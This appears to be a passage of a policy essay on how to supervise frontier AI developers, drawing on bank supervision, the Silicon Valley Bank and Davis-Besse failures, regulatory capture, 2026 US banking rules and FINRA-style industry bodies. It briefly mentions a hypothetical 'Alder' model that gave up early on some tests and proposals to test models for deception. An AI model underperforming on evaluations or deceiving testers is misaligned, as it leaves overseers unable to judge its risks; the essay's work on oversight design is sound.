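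Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors were far more likely than state supervisors to lower a bank's rating, and state supervisors were somewhat more likely to raise it again.

| Change in rating | Share made by federal supervisors | Share made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for opinion. Banks responded to the tougher federal examinations by reporting more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

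Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence, beyond the ratings themselves, that the federal supervisors were right and not merely harsh. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a bank with a wide gap between its state and federal ratings was more likely to get into severe trouble later. These are correlations, so some of the difference may come from other features of those states. The sample also consists mostly of small, healthy banks, because a bank leaves the rotation if its rating falls below 2.

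State supervisors were most lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried that a crackdown would hurt the local economy. They also had less money and fewer trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs in banking.

This inconsistency is a problem for companies, which can do the same thing two years in a row and get different verdicts because a different official came. The more serious problem for the public is that some supervisors became more lenient just when banks were under strain. An AI supervisor might face pressure to do the same if a slowdown at one developer threatened the stock market or a defence contract.

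### Choosing which factories to inspect

When officials cannot examine everything, choosing which cases to examine works better than checking at random only if they can tell which ones most need attention. An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether they can.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. The regulator inspected about half the plants as usual, choosing which to visit and how often. The other half got extra inspections, which more than doubled the total and were allocated among those plants at random. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, an environmental engineer and a scientist carried out each visit.

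Doubling the inspections barely improved compliance, probably because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves. The experiment had changed both the number of inspections and who chose them. To separate these effects, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of a regulator that knows roughly how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's key quantities.

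Judging by the model, officials concentrated inspections heavily on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those officials thought dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This is the best evidence in the section for discretion itself, but it covers only how officials choose where to look, not how well they respond to what they find. The threefold advantage also comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions. Officials achieved it with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

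The random inspections were useful in their own right because they reached plants that officials would have ignored. An agency that inspects only the companies it already suspects can't learn which others need attention.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Averages across hundreds of companies can hide failures at the few that matter most. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew about $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* described the collapse as the second-biggest bank failure in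 US history.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own role in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (Federal Reserve, 2023). Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which listed mismanagement by the bank's directors and managers as the first cause. It also concluded that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, and that they did too little about the ones they found.

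Supervisors had enough information to act. The bank's published accounts showed large paper losses on its bonds, so even an outsider could have seen the danger. Supervisors had criticised the bank's planning for a cash shortage in late 2021, more than a year before the run. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The supervisors lacked some of the judgement they needed. They had rated the bank's exposure to interest rates as satisfactory for too long, and were still planning to lower that rating when the bank collapsed. They saw many separate faults but did not recognise how quickly these could combine to destroy the bank.

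The supervisors' larger failing was their reluctance to act. In the summer of 2022 they began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, a fairly mild enforcement step, and they still had not issued it the following March. *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) quotes Barr's statement that "Federal Reserve supervisors failed to take forceful enough action." Part of the reason was policy set above the examiners' level. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (bankregblog) highlights the review's finding that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision". The delay in issuing the memorandum is hard to dispute, but Barr had taken office only in July 2022, so the criticism of policy fell mainly on his predecessors, and an agency that reviews itself may prefer explanations that call for more supervision.

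Stricter rules might have helped. The bank faced lighter capital and cash requirements than it would have under earlier policy. According to the review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. A fixed requirement has a clear advantage in a case like this because it applies without anyone having to make an unpopular decision.

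### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, the most intensive form of supervision in American industry. In March 2002 workers there found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the highly pressurised water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, and the plant would have needed its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

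The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacked some information. Nobody had properly inspected the lid, which was hard to reach and covered in deposits, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had told the commission that its past inspections were better than they were. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

But the inspectors knew that boric acid had collected on the lid and that deposits kept clogging the filters of air monitors inside the reactor building. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the inspectors had not understood what these warning signs meant, and so had not fully reported them to colleagues who might have. The commission also regarded FirstEnergy as a good operator, which led it to inspect less and ask fewer questions. The main failure on site was one of judgement, because people who saw the plant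 every day lacked the knowledge to recognise a clogged filter as alarming.

Officials higher up in the commission lacked the will to act. After dangerous cracks were found in similar nozzles at another plant, the commission asked operators of vulnerable plants in August 2001 to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned shutdown in the spring. Commission staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that this decision was made largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

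Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because supervision failed. When a resident inspector notices a bad valve and the operator replaces it, hardly anyone hears about it. The two cases therefore show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. Officials had the legal power to step in in both cases. More access might have exposed the hole at Davis-Besse, but it would have helped little at Silicon Valley Bank.

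### How far the evidence applies to AI

Like a bank, an AI developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for has an incentive to take too much risk. The owners of a savings and loan association kept the profits from a successful gamble, while the insurance fund covered most of the losses from a large failure. It is therefore plausible that developers, like the associations, would take more risks if nobody supervised them.

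AI supervisors would be much less certain to recognise those risks. Lenders have recorded defaults for centuries, and the associations' regulator had known for years which loans were dangerous. Until 1980 it required capital of 3 percent against mortgages on family homes, 7 percent against loans on commercial property and 8 percent against construction loans. The staff who arrived in 1986 knew what to look for. Bank supervisors also use accepted measures such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a set of investments could lose over a given period. Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident will damage the reactor's core.

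Frontier AI has neither a long record of losses nor an agreed measure of risk. A supervisor cannot look up how often models with a certain test result go on to cause serious harm, because too few have. Even the inspectors in Gujarat, who could measure chimney emissions, had poor information. The size of the effects found in other industries also may not carry over to AI. If 20 percent more supervision goes with 10 percent steadier earnings, we still can't estimate how much it would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

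Bennett accepts that AI lacks the established safety methods of finance and nuclear power, but argues that this strengthens the case for a flexible regime over a rules-based one. A supervisor can change what it asks for as the science improves.

The reply is convincing as a comparison with detailed rules, but it is a weaker reason to expect supervision to work. Supervisors at Davis-Besse were free to ask about the filters, but that freedom was of little use because they didn't know they should ask. Poor measures also make it easier for a company to argue with a supervisor who wants to stop something, and for the supervisor to give in.

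Agreed measures are not a complete protection either, because a precise number can make officials more confident even when it leaves out a serious risk. When the commission's staff let Davis-Besse keep running, they relied partly on an estimate of the risk of core damage. The estimate covered cracked nozzles but not a hole in the lid, because nobody knew there was one.

Frontier AI also moves faster than these industries, which makes the weaknesses in these cases more serious. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months on a document they never issued. Frontier developers now release several models in that time. An AI supervisor that took as long over each step could assess every model correctly and still act too late. This is a good argument for giving each finding a deadline and a default consequence if the company misses it.

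The evidence on the downsides of supervision applies least well to AI. Bank studies measure growth and profits, and a bank that makes fewer bad loans can make more good ones instead. In AI, the most important downside is the delay or loss of useful products, and none of these studies measures anything like it. A developer's profits might stay high even if supervision delayed a medical tool by a year.

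Researchers will also find it hard to repeat the bank studies for AI. Hirtle and colleagues had nearly 3,000 quarterly observations of top-ranked bank groups, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, and none has a close match under lighter supervision. But a supervisor could produce some evidence by borrowing from the other designs. It could randomly select a fifth of the projects it examines, as in Gujarat, and record whether it finds more or fewer serious problems in those than in the projects its staff choose. It could also have two teams rate the same safety case separately. If they often disagreed, the agency would learn before an accident that its verdicts depended too much on who did the rating.

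## Regulatory capture and arbitrary power

Two supervisory teams may disagree about a safety case even though both judged it honestly. Discretion can also fail because supervisors grow too close to a company to see its faults, or because they use their power to demand things the law does not require. Measures against one of these two dangers can make the other worse.

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she argued were illegal in California. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's main regulator, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because they were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and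 the Financial Crisis*, treats the case as one step in a long campaign by the Comptroller's office to free national banks from restrictions.

The office had a respectable argument that a bank may be able to lend more cheaply if it doesn't have to follow fifty sets of state rules. Arguments like this make capture hard to prove, because a captured official and an honest one who believes in lighter regulation can make the same decision and give the same reasons.

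### Money and shared outlook

The traditional explanation for regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they regulate, is self-interest. Officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, for example, or face pressure from politicians whom the companies support. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

Kwak describes another route, cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. People are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, look up to, or will have to deal with again soon. When staff setting up the new consumer bureau visited a large financial company in 2010, an executive there mistook another regulator's employee for one of the bureau's staff, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

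Experiments show that these influences are real. When researchers put people into arbitrary groups, they gave more money to members of their own group. In another study, researchers secretly picked "stars" at random after a trivia quiz, and other players then made the stars better offers in a bargaining game. But nobody can run such an experiment on bank policy, and Kwak accepts that proving cultural capture decided an outcome will usually be impossible. Measurement is still at an early stage. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 works on the subject and proposed 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for.

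The two kinds of capture need different remedies. Banning officials from taking industry jobs has no effect on an official who never wanted one but has come to share the company's view of which problems are serious.

### Why AI supervisors would be vulnerable

The pay gap between government and AI companies could encourage both kinds of capture. A supervisor who might earn several times as much at a developer has a reason not to offend it. High pay also raises the status of the developer's staff, and Kwak argues that status matters most when a subject is complex and an agency has little capacity to study it. An official who can't tell whether a new safety test is sound may trust the famous researcher who designed it.

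Close contact increases the risk of capture. Supervisors would spend their working days with the developer's staff, and some would have studied or worked with them before. They would hear much less from anyone else. When US agencies were writing new financial rules after the 2008 crisis, the head of one agency estimated that more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings were with large institutions or corporations. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the industry's influence on the American debate about AI regulation as already extensive.

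Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who care about the environment and hears regularly from well-organised environmental groups. AI safety groups could play a similar role, but they could not see the confidential files that supervisors base their decisions on.

Secrecy also hides capture once it has happened. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, examined how the Comptroller's office guarded against capture. The office did not require examiners to record the internal discussions or the conversations with bankers that led to important decisions, and it required them to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager had softened a finding after a call from the bank, a later investigator might have found no trace of it. The auditors made nine recommendations, and the office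 agreed with one.

### Remedies for capture

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* collects remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have used. Few have strong evidence behind them, and several would deprive an AI supervisor of some of the expertise it needs.

**Rotation** moves supervisors to another company at least every five years, so that someone with no loyalties or past decisions to defend takes over. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office do this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, let some case managers stay with the same large bank for years. Auditors warned that this could compromise the managers' independence, which is plausible, but they did not measure whether rotation makes supervisors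 stricter.

If a supervisor takes a year to get to know a developer, learning takes up a fifth of a five-year posting and half of a two-year one. The loss from rotation may be smaller in AI, where knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date quickly anyway. But there are so few frontier developers that a rotated supervisor would often go straight to a competitor, still knowing the first company's secrets.

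**Cooling-off periods** stop supervisors from working for a company for some time after supervising it. Wills suggests several years. The restriction removes the most obvious reward for leniency, although Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that hopes of a banking job made examiners lenient.

A cooling-off period could make supervisors much harder to recruit. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer, but only $250,000 in government or in any job outside the industry. Three years as a supervisor would cost the engineer $2.25 million in lost pay, and a two-year cooling-off period would add another $1.5 million. The auditors also warn that too many limits on careers reduce the number of skilled people available. Rechecking the recent work of anyone who leaves for a company they supervised would deter fewer recruits. That requires knowing where people go, but GAO found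 that the FDIC did not collect this information from departing examiners.

Horizontal examinations make leniency easier to spot. If reviewers find the same weakness at five developers and the supervisory team at a sixth has never mentioned it, someone can ask why. These examinations also leave less time for studying each company in depth.

**Overlapping agencies** mean that a company has to win over two sets of officials. The best evidence comes from American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. The federal ratings were tougher, which showed that some states were lenient. But this works only if both agencies watch the same company. Before 2008, financial companies had some choice of regulator, and the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to attract them by promising to be lenient. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital to make its finances look stronger.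 Two AI agencies would also have to divide a small supply of experts, which might leave neither with enough to understand a frontier model.

Wills also suggests moving supervisors off site, having outsiders review their work, hiring people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate. These measures mostly address cultural capture. They are sensible, but a devil's advocate changes little if everyone expects them to lose the argument.

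Of the possible safeguards, better record-keeping would sacrifice the least expertise. An agency could log its contacts with developers, keep its drafts, and record who disagreed with a decision and why. A reviewer could then discover that an official had been lenient, although the records wouldn't prevent the leniency. They would also help a company that believed an official had treated it unfairly.

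### The rule-of-law objection

The objection to overbearing supervisors rests on the principles that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act, that officials should treat like cases alike, and that anyone subject to public power should be able to challenge it in court. Wills acknowledges that supervisors' discretion is in tension with these principles.

A supervisor who decides case by case can't always tell a company beforehand what will be acceptable. Different supervisors also reach different verdicts, as the study of state and federal bank ratings found.

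Confidential pressure is the hardest problem. Suppose a supervisor tells a developer's head of policy that a planned product "might raise questions", and the company drops it. There is no order to appeal. The company may not be free to discuss the conversation, and it will see the same supervisor again next month. Customers who wanted the product never learn why it was dropped. By contrast, when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company at least had a letter it could dispute in public.

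### Reputation risk and closed bank accounts

This kind of pressure has long been controversial in American banking. In 1995 the Comptroller's office began to organise its examinations around nine kinds of risk, including reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity would harm a bank. This allowed examiners to ask about a bank's customers as well as its finances. Gun sellers, cryptocurrency firms and others complained that banks had closed their accounts because regulators disapproved of them. In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump accused regulators of using their influence to encourage "politicized or unlawful debanking".

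On 10 April, the Comptroller's office and the FDIC published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that bars their staff from criticising a bank, formally or informally, because of reputation risk. Staff also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views or lawful speech. The rule took effect on 9 June and restricts only the regulators, so a bank can still turn customers away on its own initiative.

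The two agencies argued that examiners could not reliably predict public opinion and that examiners' judgements had sometimes reflected personal views. The Comptroller's office also found in its own records that the separate rating for reputation risk did not help predict whether a bank would fail, once it accounted for the bank's ordinary supervisory rating.

That is good evidence that the category was of little use for predicting failures, but it doesn't show how often examiners abused it. Several commenters on the proposal objected that the agencies had not proved that regulators caused account closures. The agencies replied that the potential for misuse was reason enough to act. Others cited the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors fled, as proof that reputation matters. The agencies answered that those depositors were worried about the banks' finances, which examiners may still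 criticise.

Proof is lacking partly because of the secrecy. If a bank closes an account because of an examiner's hint, the connection is hidden from the customer and from researchers trying to count such cases. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a Federal Reserve (2026) statement that bankers generally want to respond to examiners' concerns, even informal ones. The Federal Reserve had dropped reputation risk from its own examinations in June 2025, and Bowman was introducing a proposal to make the change permanent.

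An AI supervisor would be more tempted than a bank supervisor to influence speech, because AI models answer millions of questions about politics and religion. An official who can delay a release could hint that a model should give more favorable answers about the government. A law could borrow from the banking rule and forbid supervisors from using any formal or informal power to influence lawful speech.

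### How US bank regulators limited their examiners

Bank regulators have since narrowed examiners' discretion over much more than reputation risk. In principles released in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Industry trade groups praised the principles, and Bowman's predecessor criticised them (Rugaber and Sweet, 2025). In April 2026 the heads of the supervision division went further in a memo to staff, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026).

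The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC instead made a binding rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). They issued it on 27 August, and it took effect on 2 November. It is the first regulation to define an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many enforcement actions. The table compares how serious a problem must be under each policy, leaving aside violations of law.

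| Response | Federal Reserve memo, April 2026 | Comptroller's office and FDIC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention (a private finding) | Significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or such harm has already happened | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or already has (as proposed in 2025) |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe practice | "Abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning well above significant, or such harm has already happened | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has |
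| Lesser concerns | Non-binding observation | Non-binding suggestion or observation |

Some of the changes make supervision clearer without weakening it much. Federal Reserve examiners must describe a fault plainly enough for a typical bank employee to understand it and know how to fix it. The Comptroller's office has for the first time published its internal manual on matters requiring attention, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

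Other changes leave examiners less able to find problems or make banks fix them. Federal Reserve staff are now normally expected to accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a fault, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If a bank reports a fault itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will usually treat it as an observation rather than a formal finding. This rewards candour, but a bank could also use it to avoid formal findings.

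The memo also cuts back two remedies for capture that Wills lists. Teams at the largest banks may no longer carry out horizontal reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. Where another agency is a bank's main supervisor, Federal Reserve staff should rely on that agency's work as far as possible, which a 1999 law already required. Both changes spare banks duplicated work but also make it less likely that anyone will notice a lenient team.

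The industry welcomed these changes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the April changes on balance favour the banks. But the regulators have a plausible public reason, which is that examiners were spending too much time on paperwork and too little on dangers that can bring down a bank. An elected government is also entitled to change an agency's priorities. The Smiley problem applies here too, because we can't tell from the policy alone whether capture explains it.

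The American Action Forum, a think tank, cautions that the August rule may have little effect in practice unless the culture among supervisors changes too.

### Why the new bank test would not suit AI

Critics of the August rule objected that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is "likely". They also warned that supervisors would have to ignore improbable but enormous dangers. The two agencies kept the word "likely" but declined to attach a percentage or time limit. They argued that a mere possibility of harm should not be enough for an enforcement action.

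This objection is serious in banking and would be decisive in AI. A project with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage is unlikely to do harm, but its expected damage is more than 160 times that of a project with a 60 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage.

In the hypothetical Alder case, supervisors at first knew only that the model had given up early on some tests. They could not have shown a significant probability of significant harm, so under a standard like the Federal Reserve's, they could not have issued the binding finding that led to a better test. They could only have offered an observation, which Alder could have ignored.

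An older definition would suit AI better. In 1966 John Horne, who chaired the board that regulated savings and loan associations, told Congress that an unsafe practice was imprudent conduct whose possible consequences included "abnormal risk or loss or damage". Under that wording, an abnormal risk is enough to make imprudent conduct unsafe, even if the harm is unlikely. A law on AI could require supervisors to weigh the probability of harm together with its size, and to explain in writing why the combination was unacceptable.

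The law should also measure harm to the public. The August rule measures harm to the bank, and a large bank can absorb misconduct that would ruin a small one. The agencies recognised that an employee could do serious wrong at a giant bank without threatening its finances, so they left individual employees out of the new definition.

### What the courts require

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 2024 limit what an American supervisor could do without a court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Court ruled that the manager had a right to a jury trial, because the fine was meant to punish conduct much like the fraud that juries have traditionally judged.

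The decision does not affect most of the enforcement ladder, because orders to delay a project or repair a safeguard are not fines, and juries have not traditionally decided whether to issue them. The Court also did not overrule a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers for breaking new, technical workplace safety rules. A fine for missing a reporting deadline might fall under that older decision, while lying to supervisors looks more like fraud. The safest design is to let supervisors issue orders themselves but make them sue in federal court for large penalties. A trial could take years, so the power to delay a project would matter more in an emergency.

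*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the government observers they had to carry. Since the 1980s, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. In a new case like Smiley's, a court could not simply defer to the regulator on whether a late fee was interest. The decision therefore makes it harder for an overbearing agency to expand its powers by reinterpreting the law, or for a captured one to interpret the law in a company's favour.

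Congress can still give an agency room for judgement if it does so clearly. Under *Loper Bright*, a law may expressly let an agency define a term, and courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The August rule cites a 1978 appeals court decision that Congress meant to leave the definition of unsafe banking practices to the regulators. A new law should grant such discretion explicitly rather than rely on a court to infer it. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has demanded clear authorisation for powers of great economic importance, so the law should also list the agency's main powers, such as delaying a release or halting a training run.

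A supervision law drafted with these cases in mind could therefore:

- authorise supervisors to restrict activities that create an unreasonable risk of specified harms, considering both probability and severity;
- expressly let the agency define those terms through public rules;
- require a written order and reasons for any binding demand, and forbid penalties for ignoring an informal suggestion;
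- send large fines to a federal court.

Companies would also need a quick way to appeal. Alder's project started 16 days late, and an ordinary lawsuit would barely have begun by then. An independent panel with security clearance could hear an objection in private within five days, while the order stayed in force, and a court could review the case later.

This would not remove informal pressure entirely. A company that ignored a suggestion might find supervisors asking more questions the following month, and it would struggle to prove why. The records that help reveal capture would also help here, if the panel could read the supervisor's notes.

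### How much to publish

Publishing findings would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it would also reduce security and candour. Removing names offers little protection when there are only half a dozen developers, since an expert could probably guess which one had the fault.

Delayed publication would work better. The agency could publish a summary of each finding after two years, unless it could show a continuing security risk, and give the full file to a legislative committee or an inspector general sooner. AI changes too quickly for companies to rely on two-year-old summaries to learn the latest standards, so the summaries would be more useful for checking whether the agency had favoured anyone. For current guidance, supervisors could publish general lessons without describing the cases behind them.

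### A remit that keeps widening

Wills warns that supervisors' responsibilities may grow over time, which would burden companies and distract officials from the most serious risks. In banking, a category as broad as reputation risk can let those responsibilities grow without a new law. Examiners who began by protecting a bank from bad publicity could end up discussing which lawful businesses deserved an account.

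An AI supervisor would attract new tasks because it would already have staff and access to developers. After a scandal over chatbots and children, for example, legislators might find it easier to give the problem to the supervisor than to set up another agency. Privacy, discrimination and copyright could follow. Each addition might be reasonable on its own, but if three new subjects each took two people from a team of 15, the team would have 40 percent fewer people working on the dangers it was created to address. A wider remit would also give officials more ways to put pressure on a company they disliked.

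The simplest way to limit a supervisor's power is to list the harms it covers in the law, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyber attacks and loss of control, and require the legislature to vote on any addition. Other harms need regulators of their own, or the pressure to hand them to the supervisor will return after every scandal. The law could also restrict what supervisors do with information they come across. It might let them pass evidence of a serious crime to prosecutors, for instance, but not search a developer's files for the copyright office.

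Like any fixed rule, a closed list could leave out a danger that nobody has thought of yet. Guynn and Williams partly address this in their memo by telling examiners to report a material risk to senior managers if existing tools do not deal with it properly. An AI law could go further and let the head of the agency act on an unlisted danger for 90 days, with notice to the legislature. The power would then lapse unless legislators extended it.

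## Government agency, industry body or private verifiers

Wills would have public officials supervise frontier developers. Several leading AI executives would prefer an industry-funded body under government oversight, and some researchers would give much of the work to private verifiers. The choice affects who pays the examiners, whether they get the access they ask for, who can stop a dangerous project, and who holds the examiners to account.

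A government agency is the simplest arrangement. The law can guarantee its staff access to a developer's files and let them halt a project, and the agency answers to elected politicians and the courts. Taxes or compulsory fees on developers can fund it. Its best-known weakness is that it pays its staff much less than developers do.

In the United States, a new agency might also lack independence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. A president could therefore fire the head of an AI regulator at will. This gives voters some control over the agency, but a president could also use the agency against a company that had criticised the government. An industry body has the same problem if the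 agency that oversees it answers to the president.

### How FINRA works

Most proposals for an industry body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that watches American securities trading. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. The agency above it is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the system has four main parts:

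- A firm that trades securities for the public must normally belong to FINRA, so it can't avoid the rules by leaving.
- FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has to approve most of them and can change them.
- FINRA's examiners can demand records and testimony from any member. The SEC can also examine members itself.
- FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

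All this depends on legal compulsion. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum already coordinates risk management among most of the leading developers, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, these three features separate a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation.

An AI industry body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which would lose little of its fee income by expelling one of its 3,200 firms. If a body with six members paying equal fees expelled one, it would lose a sixth of its income and customers would lose a leading developer, so its threats of expulsion would be less believable.

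American courts limit the power a private body can have. As the Cato Institute (2026) explains, a private regulator may help run a public programme only if public officials keep final authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

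An AI body that blocked a release on its own authority could face a similar challenge, although a short delay is much milder than expulsion. According to Cato's analysis, a private regulator under little government control has public power without enough accountability, but heavy control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

### From Hassabis's plan to a voluntary accord

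According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for federal AI regulation in June 2026, and Google's used the FINRA structure. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

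The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for abilities such as hacking and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew serious enough.

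Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also want outside testing and a body that certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous systems.

Hassabis's plan is closer to licensing than to supervision. It deals mainly with finished models, which developers may already have used internally for months. The body would encourage developers to maintain good security and vet important staff, but it would have no right to examine how they do so.

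Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal, the regulator in this plan would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the AI industry would have a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it, or what part the SEC would play.

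The plan then lost momentum. Officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but progress on it had reportedly stopped by 28 August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*; Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). In mid-September, Gadinis described a version of the organisation that would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. The same week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

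On 29 September, Trump and six companies instead signed a voluntary accord, which Trump described as a way for the industry to "self-police", in the words of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to Mark Zuckerberg's account in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), each company promised internal risk reviews and outside audits, and its board would independently review the auditors' reports. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

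Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding. Hassabis had hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). So far there is no public sign of that body or of Bessent's regulator.

### What the proposals left open

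Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable choice, but they raise five questions about its design. Nguyen was a senior AI official at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

- Can the body be independent of the companies that fund it? FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside, but outsiders can acquire conflicts of interest too.
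- How will it protect national security? A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If it avoided sensitive subjects for that reason, the government might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.
- Will anyone else accept its verdicts? Allied governments may not trust an industry-funded American body, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
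- Will it have guaranteed access and enough experts? Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.
- Can it measure safety? Tests go out of date, and a certificate issued in March may be wrong by June if the system has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues treat these as design requirements rather than reasons for delay. They would separate writing safety standards from testing. Industry money could fund shared testing tools, but not the standards.

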